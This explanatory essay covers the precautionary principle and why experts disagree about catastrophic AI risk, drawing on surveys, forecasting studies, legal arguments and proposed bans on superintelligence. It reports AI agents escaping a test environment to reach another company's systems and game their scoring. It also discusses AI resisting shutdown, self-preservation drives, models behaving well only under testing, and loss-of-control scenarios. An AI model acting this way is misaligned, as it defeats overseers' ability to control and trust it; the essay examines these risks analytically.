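Sunstein makes a similar complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle. He says they require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation creates risks too. A ban on a pesticide may reduce harvests, and a ban on a drug may leave patients untreated. Sunstein concludes that the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

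Defenders can answer that few versions of the precautionary principle apply to every possible risk, however small. Steel thinks this answer is not enough, because the harmful effects of a precaution may also be plausible enough for the principle to apply. He rejects the suggestion that officials may consider only the danger they set out to prevent. Doctors give antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, but it would be unreasonable for them to ignore the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel also rejects defending the principle on the grounds that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, because a government that imposes a regulation is also acting and can cause harm itself.

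His own answer is that a precaution must be proportionate, meaning that it meets two requirements. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also be a reason against it. *Efficiency* requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that can be consistently recommended.

Moving the residents of a nursing home could kill a few of them, so a rule against any act that might cause a death would forbid the mayor both to evacuate the valley and to leave people there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have her set a safety target and then find the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose her target is to prevent any event that kills 100 people or more. If mere possibility is enough, the rule still forbids both choices, since a landslide might bury a convoy of buses on the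 mountain road. But if she requires some scientific evidence, the rule recommends evacuating and doesn't recommend against it, because the cracks are evidence of a flood risk and a survey of the road finds no sign of an unstable slope. If lowering the reservoir would meet the target with less expense and harm, including the risk to the nursing home, efficiency is a reason to do that instead.

This answers Sunstein whenever one danger is worse or better supported than the other, but not if the surveyors find equally strong evidence of a landslide that would kill as many people as the flood. Steel accepts that some actions have no consistent justification of this kind, and the mayor then has to compare the two dangers by other means. The answer also depends on her target. If she had aimed to prevent every death, she might have found no consistent version, so she should set the target before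 she knows which course it will favour.

### Asbestos and swine flu

Steel also defends precaution using the history of regulation. He finds that regulators have tended to delay too long, often because an influential group profits now while the harm is uncertain, distant or far in the future. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that officials had often imposed no regulation or only a mild one, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. His evidence probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because people are more likely to remember ignored warnings that turned out to be right than ones that turned out to be wrong.

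Asbestos is a clear case of harmful delay. A British factory inspector reported on the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and by 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to two kinds of cancer. Britain introduced controls on dust in factories in the early 1930s but did not ban white asbestos until 1999. Because the diseases can take decades to develop and past exposure cannot be undone, people went on dying long after their exposure had ended. Regulators could have acted earlier without being certain, by extending the dust controls to more workplaces while scientists studied how great the danger was.

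The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 shows how precaution can go wrong. Early that year, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people, but they could not say whether it would spread. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people by December, when the government suspended the programme after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The virus never caused a pandemic, and later studies found roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases.

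That outcome doesn't prove that Ford was wrong to prepare, any more than the safe arrival of Clifford's ship would prove that its owner was right to send it out. The danger was plausible and potentially enormous, and manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine. Starting vaccinations in October was harder to justify, because the virus still had not spread beyond Fort Dix. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited for a new outbreak, as some experts recommended. Others feared that influenza would spread faster than doctors could vaccinate people, so storing the vaccine was also risky. But it would have kept most of the protection without vaccinating millions of healthy people while the virus wasn't spreading.

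## What do experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about?

Experts disagree enormously about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has yet seen it cause one, whereas the scientists who advised President Ford on swine flu could compare the virus with those behind earlier pandemics. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or does similarly permanent damage to humanity's future, and "P(doom)" is slang for its probability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

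### What the surveys asked

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. Its fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

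The survey asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round.

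The median doubled between the two rounds. The researchers may have become more worried, but probably not twice as worried, because the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that one of four similar questions in 2023 already had a median of 10%.

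The low response rate is a bigger problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of the 2023 round, found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This makes it less likely that some groups were heavily over-represented, but it doesn't show that the people who didn't reply held the same opinions as those who did. If only 30% of the people who didn't reply would have put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32% instead of 51%. AI Impacts also thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

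The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has surveyed experts on a narrower question: the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey, which also included members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians from late spring 2026.

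A third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, assuming that people would carry on as usual. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but they used a much lower bar for "catastrophic".

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
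|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, December 2024) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) | AI directly kills more than 10% of the world's population | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| Superforecasters (same survey) | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.1%, 0.88%, 2.4% |
| Experts in the Delphi study (late 2025) | For example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

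The first two rows don't necessarily conflict. Extinction can't be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, but disempowerment need not kill anyone, and the AI Impacts question has no deadline. The two surveys also asked different people. Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because the result would not be the probability of any particular event.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of experts. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would later say that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. But someone could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and still think it very unlikely to happen. The institute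 corrected its report.

A researcher who gives a high estimate may still worry more about something other than extinction. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern when they could answer in their own words. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

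### Arrival dates are a separate question

Surveys use separate questions for when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will cause disaster, though people often treat a forecast of early arrival as a forecast of disaster. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a median date of 2042 for even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. When the question was instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Few people would expect a 56-year gap between two such similar events, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for it.

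In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The median expert expected AI to manage tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The superforecasters expected faster progress on this measure, yet they gave catastrophe about half the probability that the experts did.

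When the institute told the panel to assume rapid progress, both groups roughly doubled their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. But they would still disagree about the danger even if they agreed on how fast AI will advance.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, is the most thorough attempt to find out why such groups disagree. It describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The organisers found them through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

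At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

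The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

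Even good evidence might not bring the groups together, partly because evidence multiplies the odds each person starts with, as it did for the independent experts earlier. Suppose both groups see a discovery and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

| How many times as likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming | Sceptic, starting at 0.12% | Concerned participant, starting at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
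|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 208 | 20% | 98% | 78 |

The discovery makes the sceptic's estimate ten times as high, but the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70. Evidence strong enough to bring the sceptic to 20% would make the concerned participant almost certain of disaster. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap quickly because the concerned participant's estimate can fall much further. In practice, the groups may also disagree about how to interpret the evidence, which this example leaves out.

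### Why the gap narrowed over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question changed both the period and the outcomes, so it can't show how much each change narrowed the gap.

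Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

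The institute identified four main sources of the disagreement about this century:

- how soon AI will be far more capable than humans in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- how hard it would be, even for a very advanced AI, to kill everyone;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, but they mostly expected change to be slower and people to have more chances to correct mistakes. The study had only 22 participants, and its concerned group came largely from one movement, so it is better evidence about the reasons people give than about how many experts hold each view.

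### Two pictures of AI

Later studies looked for the reasons in larger groups. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, again about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did research on AI safety.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The safety researchers' average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about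 catastrophic risks.

Field also found that the least worried people knew least about AI safety. The survey tested familiarity with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. In the paper's table of results, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which conflicts with the table, where the remaining 37% knew at least a little. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better.

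Better explanations might help, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the arguments and still put the risk at 0.12%. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, the group whose views stand out most, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

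Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. They used several language models to break the arguments into five types of premises: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and found that 82% of the pairs had incompatible conclusions.

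For each pair that conflicted, they looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Causal claims made up 40% of these, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values only 11%. Current facts were a larger share of the premises, at 39%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will keep modifying themselves and that nobody will get a second chance after a fatal mistake.

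These results agree with the adversarial collaboration and suggest that experts aren't arguing mainly about whether extinction would be bad. But guests on one podcast are an unusual sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. This review tested how well the models extracted the arguments, and is weaker evidence that they classified the disagreements correctly.

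The five types also omit disputes about what counts as evidence. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy would reply that this history is weak evidence about a danger nobody can recover from. Koçak and colleagues class this as a disagreement about facts, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every event in the history of technology and still disagree about whether that history is relevant.

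### What events could settle

Researchers can investigate some of these disputes by testing whether AI systems resist shutdown, how long a task they can complete, and whether they pursue goals nobody gave them. Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, when it should be clear which group made better short-term forecasts. The institute leaves open how much that would tell us about 2100.

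The final question is much harder to test. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable by a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. This doesn't work well for extinction, because if the pessimists are right, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival until 2100 wouldn't prove the pessimists wrong either, since someone who gave catastrophe a 20% chance thought survival was four times as likely.

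Smaller disasters may partly test whose judgment to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a set of AI-generated forecasts of such events, which, as Harford notes, include the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. If a group badly misjudges how often AI causes losses like these, we would have reason to trust it less about larger ones. But a good record on smaller disasters would not show that someone understands how an AI might take control of a country.

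### Long arguments and the burden of proof

Other disagreements would remain even if both sides agreed on all the test results. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

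Long arguments deserve some distrust because the chance of error grows with each step. If a forecast of disaster depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole chain has a probability of only about 33%. But the concerned group described its own position as the view that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires five safeguards to work, with the same 80% chance at each step, the probability of survival is about 33% and that of disaster about 67%. The conclusion depends on whether disaster or survival is the outcome that requires everything to go right, which the multiplication can't determine.

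The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics compared AI with earlier changes in the world, which have usually been slow. The concerned group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. This is close to what Fogelin called deep disagreement, because each side's evidence would carry little weight with the other unless the other accepted its comparison. The groups still agree on a great deal, including that a test for dangerous abilities would be informative.

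In an online discussion of the study, one reader suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while anyone who predicts a break has to explain why. Another reader replied that this doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable. Both points seem right. A claim may be hard to support whether or not it is true, but listeners still need that support to judge it.

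*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) puts the burden of proof on people who want governments to act on such estimates. It argues that most official forecasts come from a validated method, while an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI may be only a guess. It also argues that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that an estimate not based on a sound method doesn't provide one.

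This is a strong objection to treating "10%" as a measurement, but it doesn't support a low estimate over a high one, because LeCun's near-zero estimate doesn't come from a validated method either. The essay itself admits that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. So the disagreement is about which side should have to justify itself while the evidence is poor, and no experiment on an AI system can decide that.

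### Who counts as an expert?

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting what society will do with them, and the 56-year gap between their two arrival dates is a reason to doubt their forecasts. Superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written reference page, superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that then happened, while experts on the subject gave 24.6%. If those figures are right, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' expectations about AI's abilities, though not necessarily their doubts about how easily an AI could kill everyone.

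Safety specialists know the arguments best, but people who think AI is harmless seldom go into AI safety. This kind of selection can be strong. Before a Harvard event on existential risk began, the audience's average risk estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Company employees also have a financial interest, though it is hard to say which way it pushes them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies.

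These surveys include few social scientists, although one of the four main disagreements is about how well society will respond. A historian of regulation may know more about that than someone who designs neural networks, and biologists and emergency planners may know more about how hard it would be to kill everyone. No profession is expert in every step from a capable AI to a catastrophe, so an outsider learns more by asking each group about the part it knows than by asking everyone for P(doom).

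Adding AI models to the panel doesn't remove the difficulty. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Human researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%, while the models' estimates centred on about 10%. Developers train these models on much of the same human writing, so by Goldman's test of independence, most of them may add very little to the first model's answer. With more time to reason, the models gave nearly the same estimates but were less certain.

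### Did 2026 change anyone's mind?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents.

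Several prominent people gave alarming estimates in the following months. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had been warning about AI since 2023, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

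These statements don't show that experts in general changed their minds. Researchers who were already worried had more reason to speak up after the incidents than those who remained calm, and journalists had more reason to quote them. Neither large survey can show whether opinion shifted, because the researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered in 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before July.

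The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a survey, possibly the same one, wanted to slow or stop this work. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% had preferred slower progress and 34% faster. The difference between the Cybernews and AI Impacts results is not good evidence of a change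 of opinion, because the two polls used different questions and samples, and 103 people are too few to show a small shift.

The July incident is evidence on two of the four disagreements. The agents sought access that nobody had asked them to seek, because it helped with another goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. The researchers who ran the test also didn't know what was happening, which should lower confidence that people will notice such problems in time. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone. A sceptic can also point out that the agents were trying to do well on a test, and that people usually learn from failures of this size.

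The incident also doesn't meet the crux that the two groups chose in 2023, which concerned an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown rather than breaking into a company's systems. But it is a real event of the kind the sceptics had asked for, so anyone who estimated 0.12% because there had been no demonstrations should now give a higher number. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out whether they do by asking the same panel its question about catastrophe again.

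## Is the choice about advanced AI forced, and does precaution settle it?

An AI company that must decide this month whether to train a more powerful system can't wait for LeCun and Yampolskiy to agree. A government that could regulate the company can't wait indefinitely either, nor can a group of states that might jointly limit what companies build. But these are different choices, and one may be forced when the others are not.

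There are many measures between building and banning *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. People often describe the decision as a choice between only those two, but they don't cover all the options, just as going out with or without an umbrella doesn't in James's example.

### Three choosers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, found that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that models they had trained would help a novice make a biological weapon. They released the models with extra safeguards.

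Releasing the model and holding it back are both live options for the laboratory. It could spend another month on tests and still release the model afterwards, so the choice is not forced if the goal is to get the model to customers safely. The choice may be forced if the goal is to stay ahead of a competitor who will release a similar model this week.

Whether the choice is momentous depends partly on how the laboratory releases the model. The laboratory can withdraw a model that customers use on the laboratory's own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, other people can copy them and the laboratory can never recall them. Training can also be dangerous before any release, as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 showed.

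A government faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If officials act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work or do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Companies keep building new systems while officials wait, so the choice of whether to protect people from those systems is forced.

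The deadline may also be earlier than it looks. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts. Suppose that passing a law and hiring inspectors takes four years. A government that starts now will be ready in year four, and one that starts in two years will be ready in year six. The delay matters only if a dangerous system arrives between those dates. If an official puts the probability of that at 15%, she accepts a 15% chance that waiting will leave the country without a law it could have had in time. If she had good reason to think that no such system could arrive for 20 years, she could safely wait.

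A group of states has options that its members lack separately. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement in other countries, might gain a couple of years. So no single state can choose to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Even for a group, the option is barely live at present. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour such an agreement, admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

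In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain why a ban on advanced AI would be difficult. People would have to agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, and even then many would have strong incentives to keep developing it. Each participant is also in a race that it can't end by itself. A ban would have to survive these pressures for as long as the danger lasted, which might be thousands of years.

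States can also lose the option without deciding to reject it. Inspectors could check compliance with a limit on AI training today because training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. If more manufacturers learn to make the chips, or researchers find ways to train powerful systems with fewer of them, a treaty that is feasible now may become unenforceable. Nobody can say when that would happen, so this deadline is much less definite than the patient's.

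### Measures between building and banning

The effect of postponing a measure for a year depends on what could happen during that year.

| Measure | Effect of waiting a year | Does waiting amount to rejecting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Companies release a year's models without the tests | Yes for those models, but not for later ones |
| Reporting serious incidents | Regulators miss evidence, though they may recover some of it later | Partly |
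| Limiting the publication of weights | People keep copies of any weights that companies publish | Yes, permanently, for those models |
| Promising to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold | None, unless a model crosses the threshold that year | Only if one does |
| Capping the size of training runs by treaty | Chips spread and inspections become harder | Not at first, but it may in time |
| Strengthening hospitals, power grids and computer security | They stay vulnerable for another year | Only for attacks or accidents that year |

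Some governments have already adopted the milder measures. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53 covers incident reporting and the disclosure of companies' safety plans. These laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Testing has a further weakness because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave well only during tests.

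Officials can require incident reports without settling the probability of extinction. Sceptics can support reporting because it may show that the fears are exaggerated, and pessimists because it may persuade the sceptics. Limits on publishing model weights are more contentious. Published weights let university researchers study models they couldn't afford to train, but publication can't be undone if it proves to be a mistake.

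People who all want to be careful may still disagree about which measure is the careful one. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI:

- scientists may never manage to build a system powerful enough to destroy humanity;
- governments may ban research that would lead to one;
- powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us;
- people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

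Each possibility supports a different policy. Someone who relies on scientific barriers has little to do. Someone who relies on a ban should be ready to push for one when an AI accident alarms the public. Someone who relies on detection should work hard to prevent the accident. These people could all agree to be cautious and still act differently, because they disagree about what would keep them safe.

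### The missing method of control

Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues for precaution because nobody knows how to make sure AI systems that equal or surpass human experts would do what their developers intend and not turn against people. Companies are trying to build such systems, and a mistake could be irreversible. He therefore thinks anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and he finds that many of their arguments are only intuitions.

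This argument doesn't need a figure for the probability of disaster. Sceptics usually ask worried people to show how an AI would kill everyone, but Bengio asks sceptics to show how people would keep control of it.

A sceptic can reply that engineers seldom know how to make a machine safe before they know how it will work. Nobody in 1900 could have proved that jet airliners would be safe, and it would have been a mistake to stop building aeroplanes until somebody could. But engineers could learn from crashes because each one left most of the world unharmed. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to try again, engineers would need a method of controlling the system before they built it.

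The missing method is therefore a strong reason to fund research on control and prepare laws now. It is also a reason to stop before any step that might produce an uncontrollable system, but experts disagree about which step that would be. Bengio says that if all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could "just" avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing such a system, but they would still have to agree on which experiments carry that risk.

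### Does the law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and that governments have no right to wait for the experts to agree.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle. It concerns the environment, but later treaties and court decisions have applied precaution to chemicals, food and public health. They conclude that precaution has become a general principle of law and covers any threat to humanity's existence. They then combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which they think requires states to protect people from dangers that others create. Relying on human rights law would have a practical advantage, because human rights courts already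 exist and can hear complaints.

Several rulings support parts of this argument. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered states' duties towards mining companies on the deep seabed. It held that states must take precautions when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In another case, the tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to share information about the risks of a nuclear plant.

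In their notes, Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities that count against their conclusion. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law, precaution applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues make a reasonable argument for extending the law, but no court mentioned in their article has ruled that states must regulate AI to prevent extinction.

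They would also like AI developers to bear the burden of proof, so that no company could sell a system until it fully understood the possible harms, including extinction. They admit that this reading of precaution does not have enough international support. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach to the treaty before it did not reverse the burden of proof. Developers also could not meet a demand for full understanding, since nobody fully understands the AI systems already on sale.

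Trade law deals more directly with disagreement between experts. In a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A government that restricted AI on the advice of worried experts could use this ruling if another country challenged the restriction as a barrier to trade. But the ruling doesn't require governments to follow the minority opinion.

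Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a state could meet much of its duty by investigating the danger, informing the public and cooperating with other states. It could not legally use expert disagreement as an excuse for doing nothing, but it would still have to choose between compulsory testing and a ban.

### Waiting for a consensus

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, published a statement that comes much closer to a ban. Its tens of thousands of signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The full text is in the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

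This conditional prohibition would let companies keep developing AI tools that fall short of superintelligence. But the condition has an unusual effect when experts have no shared standard for judging who is right. The opposite rule, by contrast, would let companies proceed until there was a consensus that superintelligence was dangerous.

| Rule | Experts agree it is safe | Experts agree it is dangerous | Experts go on disagreeing |
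|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit until there is a consensus on safety | Permit, if the public agrees | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Permit until there is a consensus on danger | Permit | Prohibit | Permit |

Apart from the need for public support, the two rules differ only in the last column, which describes the present situation. Each rule sets a default while nobody knows which experts are right, so the choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse and on the drawbacks of each default.

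A consensus condition also gives a minority a veto. Suppose governments count 90% agreement among 1,000 experts as broad consensus, and 150 of the experts believe that no test could show a superintelligent system to be safe. The prohibition would be permanent, however well the tests went. If those 150 could instead name a result that would satisfy them, researchers would know what to aim for.

Governments could make the condition more workable by agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence of control and who would judge it. This would be hard because the same people disagree about how much a test of a weaker system reveals about a stronger one. They also disagree about who is an expert. If only safety researchers voted, the prohibition might last far longer than if all machine-learning researchers did. Still, a list of required results would give developers something to work towards,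 which "broad scientific consensus" doesn't.

*The perpetual technological cage*, written by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. This argument is about consent and has little to do with evidence. A surgeon who is right that an operation is safe may still need the patient's permission, and the same reasoning explains why the signatories also require public support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organisers' poll found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But campaigners commissioned the poll, and most people will have had little reason to think about what a prohibition would involve.

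Scher and colleagues describe an international agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could build stronger systems without exceeding the limit.

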